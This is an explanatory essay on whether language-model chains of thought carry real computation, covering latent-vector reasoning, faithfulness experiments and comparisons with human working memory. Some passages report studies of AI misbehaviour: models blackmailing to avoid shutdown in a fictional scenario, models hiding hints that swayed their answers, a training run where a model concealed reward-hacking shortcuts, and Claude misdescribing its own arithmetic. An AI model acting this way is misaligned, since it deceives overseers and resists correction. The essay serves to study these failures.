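Suppose the model writes "21 * 2 = 44". It can then write "check: 44 / 2 = 22" and, since the result should have been 21, correct itself with "so 21 * 2 = 42". The 44 remains in the text, so in later steps attention has to retrieve the 42 and ignore the 44. Merrill and Sabharwal's imitation of a Turing machine solves the same problem by always using the latest entry for each tape square.

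Written results can also determine which operation comes next. Given the instruction "add two; if the result is above five, halve it, otherwise double it", a model that starts with 4 writes "4 + 2 = 6". The next pass can read the 6 and begin halving it. If the model starts with 2, it writes "2 + 2 = 4" and then doubles the 4. Through reinforcement learning, models also learn to use written results to make choices that the instruction doesn't specify, such as when to check a result or abandon an approach. A model that starts with the wrong approach uses more tokens but can still reach the right answer.

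Reinforcement learning changes how well a model uses its passes, which the theorems leave open, but it doesn't add layers or widen the channel. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that ordinary training makes the chain of thought resemble human writing, while reinforcement learning on reasoning rewards it for being useful. They think the first influence has been stronger so far, but that much more reinforcement learning could make the text harder for people to interpret.

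### Feeding back vectors instead of words

A model can also return its results to the first layer without turning them into words. *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method for this called Coconut, short for "chain of continuous thought". After reading the question, the model uses the vector from its last layer directly as the input to the first layer at the next position. It repeats this several times before it returns to writing words. The results still go from the last layer back to the first, but as a full vector instead of 17 bits.

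The model has to learn to use these vectors. According to *Hybrid Reasoning Agents* (2026), training starts with written reasoning and replaces the written steps with vectors in stages. By the end, the model writes only the answer.

Hao and colleagues report that Coconut outperformed written steps on certain logic problems that require a lot of search, and gave a better balance between accuracy and computation. They attribute this to a vector's ability to represent several possible next steps at once. Suppose a puzzle states that every wug is a blick and every wug is a dax, and the task is to find out whether a wug is a fep. A written chain has to follow one branch first, but a vector can represent both "blick" and "dax", so the next pass can explore both branches. Hao and colleagues compare this to breadth-first search, an algorithm that examines all the options the same number of steps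 away before going further. However, written steps still did better on grade-school math problems.

Other methods differ in what they feed back:

- CODI trains a model that reasons in vectors to imitate one that writes its steps. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) explains that the student has to give the correct answer and also match the teacher's internal activity at particular steps.
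- SoftThinking feeds back a mixture of word vectors, weighted by their probabilities. If a model gives "21" a probability of 90 percent and "22" a probability of 10 percent, the next input contains some of each, so the doubt that a token would discard is still there.
- SoftCoT uses a small assistant model to produce vectors that guide the main model. These vectors are not the main model's own results, so this is not a case of a model rereading its own work.

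Recurrent-depth models loop within a single position, sending a vector through the same block of layers several times before producing a token. The lower layers of the block can then use what the upper layers have computed. Biran and colleagues' back-patching experiments had already suggested that this could help. In 2025 Jonas Geiping and colleagues trained Huginn, a recurrent-depth model with 3.5 billion parameters, and found that it did better on reasoning tests when it repeated its block more times.

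Loops of this kind greatly increase the amount of computation a model can do between readable tokens. If Gemma 3 27B could feed back ten vectors before writing a word, it would run eleven passes in a row to produce that word. Its opaque serial depth could then reach about 128,000 instead of 11,662, assuming nobody could interpret the vectors. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that developers may want to avoid recurrent designs for this reason.

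A loop makes stepwise computation possible but doesn't guarantee it. A model could work out most of the answer on its first pass and use the remaining passes to refine it, or it could recognize a familiar type of problem and guess. Better scores with more passes would not distinguish these cases. CODI's training pushes the vectors to match the steps of a written solution, so finding those steps in the vectors would show that the training worked, but not that the model needs the steps to reach its answer.

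Wenquan Lu and colleagues looked for intermediate results in Huginn while it did arithmetic. They found little evidence that these results appeared in order before the answer. In their tests, extra repetitions improved accuracy only slightly, and Huginn remained much less accurate than models that write out their steps. But their readings depended heavily on the layer and the decoding method, so Huginn may represent its steps in a form their tools missed.

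Swapping vectors between problems would be a better test. While a model with fed-back vectors works on (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, an experimenter could replace its first vector with one from (5 + 17) × 3 + 7. If the vector carries the sum and the later passes get the remaining operations from the original question, the answer should change from 49 to 22 × 2 + 7 = 51. If the vector already contains the other problem's final answer, the model should output 73. An unchanged 49 would suggest that the later passes did not use the vector and worked from the question.

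## Do the written steps carry the computation?

When a model writes "4 + 17 = 21, 21 * 2 = 42, 42 + 7 = 49", each step appears to use the previous result. But Claude can also reach 49 without writing the steps, so it might have the answer before it writes "21" and include the steps only because worked solutions usually contain them. An experimenter can test this by changing the 21 to 31. If the later steps depend on the text, the model should go on to write 62 and then 69. If it still writes 49, it may have ignored the 31 or read it and corrected the error.

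A model's written reasoning can relate to its answer in at least three ways. The model may need the text and use it to reach the answer, it may write the text after settling on an answer, or it may use the text but leave out something that influenced the answer.

### Cutting, altering and rewording the text

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) ran four tests on a chat assistant with 175 billion parameters, using eight sets of multiple-choice questions.

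- **Truncation:** They cut the reasoning off after a certain sentence and asked for the answer. If it matches the answer after the full text, the model didn't need the rest.
- **Inserted error:** They put a mistake into one sentence and let the model continue. If the answer never changes, the model may be ignoring its text.
- **Paraphrase:** They reworded the beginning. If accuracy drops, the original wording may have carried information that human readers can't see.
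- **Filler:** They replaced the reasoning with dots. If accuracy holds up, the model needed the extra passes more than the words.

One question was about a fictional people, 30 percent of whom own a TV. Of those owners, 24 percent have at least four. The model multiplied the two figures and correctly answered that 7.2 percent of the population have at least four TVs. When the researchers changed the 24 to 20 in its reasoning, the model used the altered number in the multiplication and wrote that the result was 6 percent. No answer option matched, and it chose 4.67 percent, although 7.2 was slightly closer.

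The table shows how much the answers depended on the text in five of the eight sets. A score of 0 means the intervention never changed the answer, and higher scores mean it changed the answer more often.

| Questions | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning | Dependence (truncation) | Dependence (inserted error) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 28% | 43% | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| LogiQA (logic) | 42% | 43% | 0.26 | 0.31 |
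| HellaSwag (completing a text) | 71% | 66% | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 82% | 84% | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| ARC Easy (grade-school science) | 96% | 96% | 0.02 | 0.07 |

The model depended most on its written steps for algebra, where writing them also helped it most. It hardly needed them on the easiest science questions. The logic questions show that a model can use its written steps without benefiting much from them.

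Inserted errors changed more answers than truncation did. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) reports a similar difference in newer reasoning models, which often copied a wrong final value that the researchers had inserted. When the text stops early, a model may be able to work out the rest without writing it out, but when the text contains a wrong number, the model can copy it. An edit can therefore show that a model will use a written result, but not that it needs one.

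Paraphrasing the written steps made little difference to accuracy, which is evidence against the wording containing a hidden code. The logic of the steps also sometimes matters less than expected. Pan and colleagues cite studies in which models reached correct answers after seeing worked examples with invalid reasoning, as long as the examples had a coherent structure.

### Dots instead of words

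Lanham and colleagues found that dots didn't improve accuracy, so the extra passes alone could not explain why written reasoning helped. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024) showed that small transformers could learn to compute over dots, but only with special training on problems whose steps can run in parallel. Some large models now benefit from dots without such training.

In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) gave models small systems of equations. In a simplified example, ab = 51 and da = 2ab − 21, and the model has to find 3da − 79. To reach the answer, 164, it needs the intermediate value da = 81. DeepSeek V3 solved 31 percent of such problems when it answered at once and 61 percent with filler before the answer. Kimi K2.5, a reasoning model, benefited even when it wrote the filler itself, with 25 dots raising its accuracy from 28.7 to 39.2 percent.

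The researchers could read the intermediate values in the models' internal activity at the dots. To test whether DeepSeek V3 used these values, they replaced the activity at the dots with activity from a problem that had a different intermediate value. The answer changed in 34.7 percent of cases, but it changed to the one implied by the new value in only 6.4 percent. The answer therefore depended on the activity at the dots, but replacing that activity disrupted the computation more often than it redirected it.

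Dots can't replace a long written calculation, because a dot is the same token whatever the model has computed, so it returns no result to the lowest layers. With dots, the intermediate values appeared in the same order across the layers as when the model answered immediately, but spread over more positions. When the model wrote words, each value appeared just before the model wrote it. Still, a higher score after written reasoning doesn't by itself prove that the words carried the results, since some of the gain could come from the extra positions.

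### Changing a step when the right consequence is known

A changed answer is weak evidence that the model used its written steps if any disturbance could have caused the change. *Breaking the Chain* (2026) therefore uses tasks in which a fixed rule turns the intermediate result into the answer. For example, if a model grades a student's work by adding scores of 2, 1 and 0, changing the 0 to a 2 should raise the total from 3 to 5.

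In *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026) changed a model's internal activity and predicted what its answer should become. Qwen3-4B, a model with about 4 billion parameters, read a list of facts about invented words and had to follow two to six of them in order, writing down the item it reached at each step. The researchers then changed one fact so that the model wrote a different item at one step, and copied the model's internal activity at that item into the run with the original facts. The original list contained the facts needed to continue from the new item, so the researchers could work out the final answer it should lead to.

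The model gave that answer in 76.9 percent of cases, compared with 11.3 percent when the researchers copied the activity to a random position. When they typed the new item into the text instead, the model gave that answer in 88.2 percent of cases. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane conclude that text editing overstates how much models rely on their steps. The gap could also mean that their method understates this reliance, because they copied the activity at one layer and the layers below still had the original word.

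Typing in a word also rules out relay, because a typed word can't contain a final answer computed in another run. The model has to look up the rest. Most written steps on these problems are therefore real intermediate results.

### Sentences that decide where the reasoning goes

Reasoning models often repeat or correct themselves, so if a researcher deletes a step, the model may write it again. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) dealt with this in *Thought Anchors* by resampling. They had the model continue 100 times from just before a sentence and kept the continuations in which the new sentence meant something different. They then compared the final answers with those from 100 continuations that included the original sentence.

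They tested a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model on ten math problems that it solved between 25 and 75 percent of the time. One problem asked how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model first reasoned that each of the five digits takes four binary digits, which gives 20. In its thirteenth sentence, it proposed converting the number to decimal instead. It got 419,430 and used that to find the correct answer, 19. Later it noticed that the two results disagreed and explained that 6 is 0110 in binary, so the zero at the front of the number doesn't count.

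Resampling showed that the chance of a correct answer fell until the thirteenth sentence and then rose sharply. Across all the problems, sentences where the model made a plan or reconsidered an earlier step affected the outcome more than those where it calculated something or recalled a fact.

The calculations can still be necessary. Once the reasoning includes a plan to convert 66666 to decimal, the model will probably write 419,430 in most continuations, so resampling that sentence would change little even though the next step needs the number. When the researchers interrupted the model and made it answer, calculations had the largest effect. The results differ because resampling finds the points where the outcome was still open, while interruption measures the model's progress toward the answer.

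*Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) used resampling to test whether the reasons a model gives affect what it does. In a fictional scenario, a model faces being shut down and has found out about an affair that it can use for blackmail. Before making the threat, some models wrote sentences about putting their own survival first. When the researchers resampled the reasoning until it contained no such sentence, the outcomes hardly changed, so the stated motive did little to produce the blackmail. Sentences containing plans for the blackmail had more effect.

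The same study found that handwritten sentences against blackmail often had little effect, because the model ignored or overrode them. Sentences with a similar meaning worked much better when the model generated them through resampling. So editing experiments can underestimate the role of the text as well as overestimate it.

### Answers that come before the reasoning

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) investigated how early two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B, settle on their answers. They trained a probe, a small classifier that predicts a model's final answer from its internal activity so far. They also interrupted the model and made it answer, and they had another language model read the written reasoning and report whether it had reached a conclusion.

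On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the probe and the interruptions often revealed the answer near the beginning of the reasoning, well before a reader of the text could tell what it was. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, R1's answer became clearer at about the same rate with all three methods.

One MMLU question asked what people meant by "New World Order". The probe predicted R1's answer with over 90 percent confidence before R1 began its reasoning. Although R1 had already settled on an answer, it wrote that it needed to recall the term, then went through all four options three times.

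Another question was about the output of a line of Python 3 code. The probe first predicted the Python 2 answer, with confidence that rose to 90 percent. At the 38th step, R1 wrote about a difference between the versions, and both the text and the probe's prediction changed to another answer. The model seems to have needed and used this text, although the probe can't show whether the written words caused the change or only accompanied it.

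When the researchers stopped R1 as soon as the probe reached 95 percent confidence, they saved 68 percent of the tokens on MMLU and kept 97 percent of the accuracy. Most of the reasoning text was therefore unnecessary for getting the answer right. But a model might still copy a false conclusion that someone inserted into that text, so editing a sentence can change the answer even if the original sentence was unnecessary.

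### Does dependence on the text grow with difficulty?

The results for R1 suggest that models rely more on their written steps when a question is harder. So do those of Lanham and colleagues, whose model relied more on its written reasoning for algebra than for easy science questions. They also found that larger models generally relied on their written reasoning less than smaller ones. How hard a question is depends on the model, and a more capable model can answer more questions without the written steps.

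The lookup experiment complicates this. Qwen3-4B's dependence on its written steps stayed between 75 and 79 percent at every problem length. In the smaller Qwen3-1.7B, dependence fell from 68 percent on two-step problems to 30 percent on six-step ones. The drop is strange because the researchers counted only runs that the model had originally answered correctly. The model may have found some items by going back to the list of facts instead of using its own previous step.

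Longer problems therefore increase the need for written steps, but they don't guarantee that a weak model will use them.

### What the text leaves out

In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models example questions whose correct answer was always (A). The models then chose (A) more often on new questions and wrote plausible explanations that didn't mention the pattern.

Later studies put a hint in the question itself, such as a remark that a professor favors (B). Researchers take the cases where the hint changed the answer and count how often the model acknowledges it. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Yanda Chen and colleagues in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25 percent of cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39 percent. Young's own tests of 12 open models gave rates from 39.7 to 89.9 percent. These rates depend partly on how the cases are classified, since three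 methods applied to the same cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

Reasoning models write a chain of thought and then a separate answer for the user, which can omit influences that appear in the chain of thought. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports on 10,506 cases in which a hint had influenced a model. The model acknowledged the hint only in its chain of thought in 55.4 percent of these cases, and in neither text in 11.8 percent.

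A chain of thought can carry a hint's effect without mentioning the hint. Macar and colleagues collected reasoning in which a model had followed a misleading hint but never mentioned it. They gave the opening sentences to the same model with the same question but no hint, and let it continue. The more of the old reasoning the model received, the more often it chose the hinted answer. The rise was usually gradual, with no single sentence responsible. The hint seems to have influenced many small choices, such as which fact to recall and whether to reconsider. The word "Wait" appeared 30 percent less often when the model had a hint.

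Training can make such omissions more common. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run, separate from any production model, that put direct pressure on what the model wrote in its reasoning. The model sometimes took shortcuts to earn a high score without doing the task as intended. The share of shortcuts it didn't mention rose from 11.2 percent at the start of the run to 36.4 percent by the end.

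Words associated with shortcuts became 61 percent less frequent in the model's reasoning during the run, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions increased by 26 percent. Someone reading only the reasoning would have thought the model was taking fewer shortcuts. In a comparable run without this pressure on the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the beginning. The pressure therefore seems to have made the model write less about its shortcuts, but it did not stop the model from taking them.

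A model's explanation can also describe a method the model didn't use. In 2025, Anthropic researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One path through the model estimated the sum, while another computed the last digit, 5, from the 6 and the 9. Together they gave 95. When the researchers asked Claude how it had done this, it described the method taught in school: add the ones, carry the 1, and add the tens.

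Claude gave this mistaken explanation after the answer, so it could not have been part of the calculation. But if a model writes the same words, "6 + 9 = 15, carry the 1", before answering, later passes can use the 15 and the 1.

### How well people report their own reasoning

People also leave things out when they report their thinking. The psychologists Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued in *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980) that people can report information while it is in short-term memory. Thinking aloud during a task therefore gives useful evidence about intermediate results, but little about processes that never put anything into short-term memory. People who explain their thinking later may also add what seems plausible.

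Someone adding 36 and 59 aloud might say "fifteen, carry the one" without being able to say how 6 and 9 became 15. In the pointing experiments, finger movements revealed such hidden stages. Claude was similarly unable to describe its addition circuit. Unlike the person, however, it also reported intermediate results, such as a carried 1, that the researchers did not find in its calculation.

People can also give reasons for choices they never made. In a 2005 study of what they called choice blindness, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues asked people which of two photographed faces was more attractive, then asked them to explain their choice. Sometimes the researchers used sleight of hand to give people the photograph they had rejected. People detected no more than about a quarter of these switches. When they missed a switch, they gave reasons for choosing the face they had rejected,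 sometimes mentioning details that only that face had, such as earrings.

Emmanuel Trouche and colleagues (2016) found something similar with arguments. They asked people to justify their answers to logic problems, then showed each person one of their own arguments as if it were someone else's. More than half of those who didn't recognize the argument as their own rejected it.

*Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) describes a related test for language models. The researchers insert a reason into a model's chain of thought, such as one to leave out Einstein, and then check whether the model discloses it. The inserted reasons influenced what the models wrote, but the models did not disclose that influence.

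A false statement in a chain of thought can make the answer wrong, just as someone working from notes may continue from a number that another person has altered. This differs from a person's mistaken explanation of a past choice, which comes too late to change how they made it.

### When the written chain is a causal chain

A written step is part of a causal chain if changing it changes the later steps in the way its content predicts. Most steps in the lookup problems pass this test. But the model may not have needed to write a step that passes, because it may have been able to get the same result another way. Claude can work out a short sum such as (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 without writing the steps, so a written 21 may be the number it uses or a copy of one it has already computed. A calculation with hundreds of dependent steps and no known shortcut has too many steps for the model's layers, so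 the intermediate results have to pass through the text.

Even then, the text may contain every number the calculation needs but omit the professor's remark that made the model stop checking too soon.

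## Time, capacity and interference compared

Psychologists have learned much of what they know about chaining in people by measuring how long extra steps take, how few things people can keep in mind, and when one task delays another. Researchers have started to measure the same things in language models. A close match would be a reason to suspect that models and people are organized similarly, but very different systems can also produce similar measurements.

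### Tokens and seconds

Andrea Gregor de Varda, Evelina Fedorenko and colleagues gave people and reasoning models the same problems in *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans* (2025). They timed the people to the millisecond. For the models, they counted the tokens in the chain of thought, because a model's running time depends more on its hardware than on the problem, as MIT News explains in *The cost of thinking*. The seven kinds of problem included arithmetic and the ARC challenge, in which the solver sees pairs of colored grids, infers the rule that changes one grid into the other, and applies it to a new grid.

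The models wrote more tokens on problems that took people longer. *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (Hu and Wang, 2026) reports that, for DeepSeek-R1, the correlation between tokens and time averaged 0.57 among problems of the same kind, which means one measure accounts for about a third of the variation in the other. Between the averages for the seven kinds of problem, the correlation was 0.97. Arithmetic took people the least time and the models the fewest tokens, and ARC took the most of both.

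The 0.97 correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because it comes from only seven points and the kinds of problem differ in more than the reasoning they require. In ARC, for example, people have to fill in the new grid by hand, which takes time however quickly they find the rule. Reading time can also inflate the correlation within one kind of problem. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.67 between the length of a question and the time people took to answer it. After the researchers removed the effect of length, the match between tokens and time was still highly significant for GPT-OSS-120B.

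Hu and Wang tested more specific predictions by comparing easy and hard versions of arithmetic problems, such as sums with and without carrying, or with two numbers and three. In 47 of 48 comparisons, the models wrote more tokens for the harder version. Carrying slowed people down when the sum was in digits but had no reliable effect when it was in words, and the larger of the two models showed the same difference. A general tendency to write more would not explain that difference. Hu and Wang also changed the models' "reasoning effort" setting and found the same correlations at every level. This is weak evidence that the match is stable, because the setting hardly changed how much the models wrote, especially for arithmetic.

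Training matters more. Hu and Wang cite an experiment in which models learned to imitate the written reasoning of models trained with reinforcement learning. The imitators also wrote long chains of thought, but their average correlation with human times was 0.34, compared with 0.64 for the models they imitated. So the match seems to come from rewarding correct answers, not just from learning to write long solutions. But in *Pseudowords as probes* (2026), which used made-up words, token counts did not generally follow human response times, except in one model, o4-mini.

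### What a match in cost leaves open

These correlations show that many of the same problems take more work for both people and models. They don't show that people and models take the same steps, or that a workspace connects those steps. A longer column of numbers takes longer to add both mentally and with an abacus, even though the methods differ.

A longer response time does not necessarily mean more steps. People are slower to compare two numbers that are close together, even though the comparison takes only one decision. Language models that write no reasoning can still show the same order of difficulty as people. *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* (2025) cites research on logic problems in which language models were more confident about the items that people answered quickly.

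Token counts can also include text that a model doesn't need, such as much of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning about general-knowledge questions. Vankov and colleagues, who criticized the original study, found long chains of thought even for problems like 2 + 2. De Varda and colleagues replied that they were describing how both systems distribute effort across problems, and that this doesn't require a shared algorithm.

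People and models also differ in when they stop. Wang (2026), in *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, reanalyzed the released data and compared successful and failed attempts. On ARC problems, the models' failed attempts were on average about twice as long as their successful ones. This is partly because hard problems take longer and cause more failures, but failed attempts were still longer when Wang compared different models on the same problem. But among people working on the same problem, those who succeeded spent about 27 percent longer than those who failed, perhaps because some people gave up early.

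The pattern was similar for intuitive reasoning but less clear for a third task, where each model made at most eight errors. A model and a person can therefore have difficulty with the same problems but follow different rules about when to continue, and a correlation across problems would not reveal that difference.

### When the steps are hard to put into words

A model can spend more tokens on a hard problem only if writing helps. Budny, Ghods and colleagues (2025), in *Visual serial processing deficits explain divergences in human and VLM reasoning*, tested vision-language models, which take images as well as text as input. They predicted that these models would make more errors on images that people inspect one part at a time, because the models can write step by step but can't examine an image step by step. They used three tasks:

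| Task | What makes it harder | Correlation between human time and model accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Find the odd one out among six geometric figures | a more complex geometric rule | −0.73 |
| Count up to eight shapes | more shapes, or overlapping ones | −0.97 |
| Judge whether a rotated character is the same or mirrored | a larger rotation | −0.88 |

A negative correlation means the models were least accurate on the images where people were slowest. People also made somewhat more errors on the harder images, but they mostly stayed accurate by taking longer. The models included GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which are now old, so the scores don't show what current models can do.

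The correlations alone are weak evidence, because an image that is hard to see would slow people down and mislead a model even without serial processing. Budny and colleagues got better evidence by giving models ways to work in steps. Written reasoning helped most when the shapes were separate and had different colors, so that a model could list them by color. In that condition, models trained to reason counted correctly 99.7 percent of the time. A model that could crop and rotate images was almost perfect on the rotation task and made no errors counting separate shapes. Neither method significantly improved the counting of overlapping shapes.

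Different colors helped the basic models count overlapping shapes, although they made people no faster. Budny and colleagues think the colors let the models refer to each shape in words. If so, training in written reasoning should also have helped with these shapes, but it didn't. The colors may instead have helped the models separate the shapes when they first processed the image.

Still, the results suggest that human and model chains can work on different things. People take steadily longer to judge a rotated character as the angle increases, as if they were turning a mental image. In workspace theory, visual processors are connected to the workspace, so a series of steps can operate on an image. A written chain of thought can pass on only what the model has put into tokens, unless a tool produces a new image as input.

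### How much fits at once

Dehaene and Naccache estimate that human working memory holds about three or four items. In their theory, the workspace has an even smaller capacity because it can attend to only one representation at a time.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports a larger number for Claude's J-space, where about 25 J-lens vectors are typically active at once. The researchers got this figure by approximating the residual stream at one position with a growing set of J-lens vectors. They stopped when another vector improved the approximation no more than a random direction would.

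However, 25 vectors represent fewer than 25 separate ideas, because related words appear together. When Claude had read just the word "shark", the lens also showed "whale", "fish", "ocean" and "submarine". The researchers therefore gave Claude lists of 80 words and checked at each comma which of them were present. They counted a word as present if it ranked among the top 25 at one or more of the middle layers.

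When the words were unrelated, only about six of those already read were present at any comma, and only one or two at any single layer. The number at each comma did not grow as the list went on. When the words came from one category, nearly all 80 appeared within the first few items, including words Claude had not read yet. Claude seems to have represented the category rather than storing each word.

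When the list changed category, the old category's words disappeared quickly. After eight animals, one color word was enough to make colors dominate. In lists of four 20-word blocks, each category lasted throughout its block and disappeared within a few words of the next block's start. This resembles a workspace where content persists until other content displaces it. But each new animal name also prompts the model to represent animals again, so the experiment doesn't show how long the category would last without more animal names.

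| What is counted | Number |
|---|---|
| Active J-lens vectors at one position and layer | about 25 |
| Unrelated list words at one position, across the middle layers | about 6 |
| Unrelated list words at one position and a single layer | 1 or 2 |
| Items in human working memory | 3 or 4 |
| Contents of the human workspace at one moment, in theory | 1 |

If the layers of a pass correspond to successive moments in the brain, the human workspace should be compared with the count for a single layer, even if another count agrees better. The count of six is a total across different layers, like counting everything that had crossed a person's mind in the last second.

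The capacity estimates for people and for Claude measure different things. Psychologists usually estimate working memory by testing what people can remember. Claude wasn't asked to remember the words, and the lens only showed which ones it was disposed to say. Each position in the text also has its own residual stream, with its own J-space content. A model reading a thousand tokens therefore has a thousand places to store results that later positions can look up, whereas a person has one workspace.

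The model can also look back at the text. Someone who hears a list has to keep the words in mind or lose them, but, as Dehaene and Naccache point out, a model's attention has equal access to all past tokens. A word that drops out of the J-space is still in the text, so the model can retrieve it if a later question requires it. The neuronal device that stored variables as temporary connections similarly combined ample storage with narrow access.

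A fairer test would use results that are not written in the text. An experimenter could ask a model to work out several sums silently and name the largest, adding more sums until the model failed. People could do the same task without paper. The model might still have an advantage, because it could keep each result at the position in the text where it computed that result.

### Two things at once

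Gurnee and colleagues also told Claude to think about two concepts at once. It could, and both concepts could appear in the J-space at the same position. But Claude had difficulty solving a multi-step arithmetic problem in the J-space while also representing another concept. Dehaene and Naccache, who had suggested looking for this kind of interference, describe the effect as moderate.

Claude did worse at arithmetic while keeping a concept in mind, but this is not yet evidence of a queue like the one that delays people's second response. Keeping a concept in mind is a memory load and doesn't require a second decision. The concept and the arithmetic might also interfere because they share the same vector, or the extra instruction might make the problem harder to follow. None of these explanations requires Claude's operations to wait for each other.

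When a person's second decision has to wait, they respond later. A forward pass always ends after the same number of layers, so if calculations had to queue within it, a short wait would move the second one to higher layers and a long wait would leave it unfinished. An unfinished calculation would resemble a missed target in the attentional blink.

To test whether a model does calculations one after another, researchers could give it two unrelated ones to do silently, such as (4 + 17) × 2 and (3 + 5) × 6, and ask it to combine the answers. They could then add a step to the first calculation and check whether the 8 from 3 + 5 appears at a different layer. If the second calculation starts only after the first finishes, the 8 should appear later by about as many layers as the added step takes. If the two run in parallel, the 8 should appear at the same layer as before.

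Written reasoning would be a poor place to run this test, because a model that writes out two calculations has to produce their tokens one after another, whatever happens inside it. People, by contrast, delay the second response even when they use a different hand for each.

### Settling on one reading

Workspace theory also predicts that a content enters the workspace through "ignition", which Dehaene and Naccache describe as a sudden increase in brain activity about a quarter of a second after a stimulus that a person becomes aware of. This activity amplifies itself and spreads to many areas, while activity from an unseen stimulus stays local and soon fades. When a stimulus is right at the threshold of awareness, the brain responds strongly on some trials and weakly on others, with few responses in between.

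Gurnee and colleagues looked for something similar by feeding Claude a blend of two words. Every token enters the first layer as a vector called an embedding. In sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___", they filled the blank with a mixture of the embeddings of two countries:

blend = (1 − α) × embedding of country B + α × embedding of country A

They raised α from 0 to 1 in small steps, using sixteen pairs of countries and forty sentences. At each layer, they measured where the model's activity fell on a scale from 0 (its activity for pure B) to 1 (its activity for pure A).

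In the early layers, the activity roughly followed the mixture, so a blend with 30 percent of country A would put it about 30 percent of the way from B to A. From about layer 38, where readable content generally begins to appear in the J-space, the activity was close to one end or the other and switched abruptly at some value of α. For the most ambiguous blends, some sentences led to country A and others to country B, with few results in between. This switch was useful for chaining if a later step had to look up the country's capital, because that step would receive one country rather than a mixture.

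Like ignition, the result is abrupt and its outcomes fall into two clusters. But in the brain, the same stimulus can cause ignition on one trial and not on the next, whereas here the outcome varied between sentences. With the blend, the choice is also between two strong contents, while ignition concerns whether a single weak content enters the workspace.

The switch also appeared in the model's activity as a whole, although it became sharp somewhat sooner in the J-space. Gurnee and colleagues cite earlier work by Janiak and colleagues, who found sharp boundaries of this kind in the middle layers without using the J-lens. So the experiment may show how middle layers separate similar inputs rather than how a workspace admits one content and excludes the rest.

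Dehaene and Naccache conclude that ignition "remains to be fully demonstrated" in the model. They propose showing a model an image at increasing contrast. If ignition occurs, the J-space should not respond to the image until the contrast reaches a threshold, and then respond fully, while the earlier layers should respond gradually more as contrast rises. Researchers would also need to show that one content keeps another out. Even if they found ignition, its mechanism would differ from the brain's, because a single pass has no loops through which activity could amplify itself.

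### Bridging a gap

Chaining mental steps requires information to last from one step to the next. Dehaene and Naccache suggested adapting a test of this from research on conditioning, in which people or animals learn that one stimulus predicts another, such as a tone predicting a puff of air to the eye. They can learn this without awareness if the tone is still sounding when the puff arrives. If the tone ends a second or two before the puff, learning seems to require awareness. Workspace theorists explain this by saying that the workspace has to keep the tone active during the gap.

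Jack Lindsey, one of the researchers on the J-space study, proposed a version for Claude. The model reads sequences in which the first word determines the last, with a varying number of unrelated words in between. For example, every sequence beginning with "violin" ends with "river". The researchers then remove the most active J-space content and test whether the model can still predict the last word. In preliminary results, the removal made the model's predictions worse across longer gaps but did not impair them when the two words were adjacent.

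The result fits workspace theory, but the gap is difficult for a language model for a different reason. A person has only a memory of a tone after it stops, while the word "violin" remains in the text. The model therefore has to find the word and identify it as relevant, but doesn't have to keep it active. A longer gap makes this harder because it adds more words to choose from.

The case without a gap may be easy for another reason. Transformers often have attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current word and copy what came after it. After "violin", such a head would produce "river" without the J-space. This shortcut fails when other words come between "violin" and the last word. Researchers could separate these explanations by filling the gap with one repeated symbol instead of different words. The shortcut would still fail, but "violin" would be easy to find. If the ablation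 still did more damage as the gap grew, distance would be a more likely cause than the number of competing words.

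## Does either form of model reasoning meet the five conditions?

Neither silent nor written chaining clearly meets all five conditions for chaining through a workspace. Silent chaining has a small shared store, but the model's fixed number of layers limits how many steps it can take. Written chaining can continue for as long as a task needs, but it stores its results in a text where everything written remains.

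| Condition | Silent chaining, within a pass | Written chaining, through the text |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Distinct processors | partly: specialized circuits, no clear modules | partly: clear only when the model calls outside tools |
| 2. Limited shared store | largely, for some contents | no: old results stay readable |
| 3. Store determines the next query | some evidence, no branching test | yes |
| 4. Receiver computes with the content | yes in Claude, unclear in Qwen | yes, when the task needs the steps |
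| 5. Cycle repeats as needed | no: the layers run out | yes, up to the maximum text length |

Most of the evidence about silent chaining comes from Claude, so those ratings may not hold for other models.

### Are there separate processors?

Workspace theory describes processors that do substantial work alone and exchange results through the workspace. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports no evidence of such modules in Claude. A transformer does have many specialized parts, but they are less self-contained than these processors. For example, some attention heads fetch earlier results, and Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 along two separate paths.

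In global workspace theory, every computation belongs to a module that receives the broadcast. In a network of overlapping circuits, many circuits may neither read the shared store nor belong to anything that does, so it is less clear what "available to all modules" would mean. Patrick Butlin, Robert Long, Derek Shiller and Dillon Plunkett discuss this problem in their part of the external commentary that Anthropic published with the paper.

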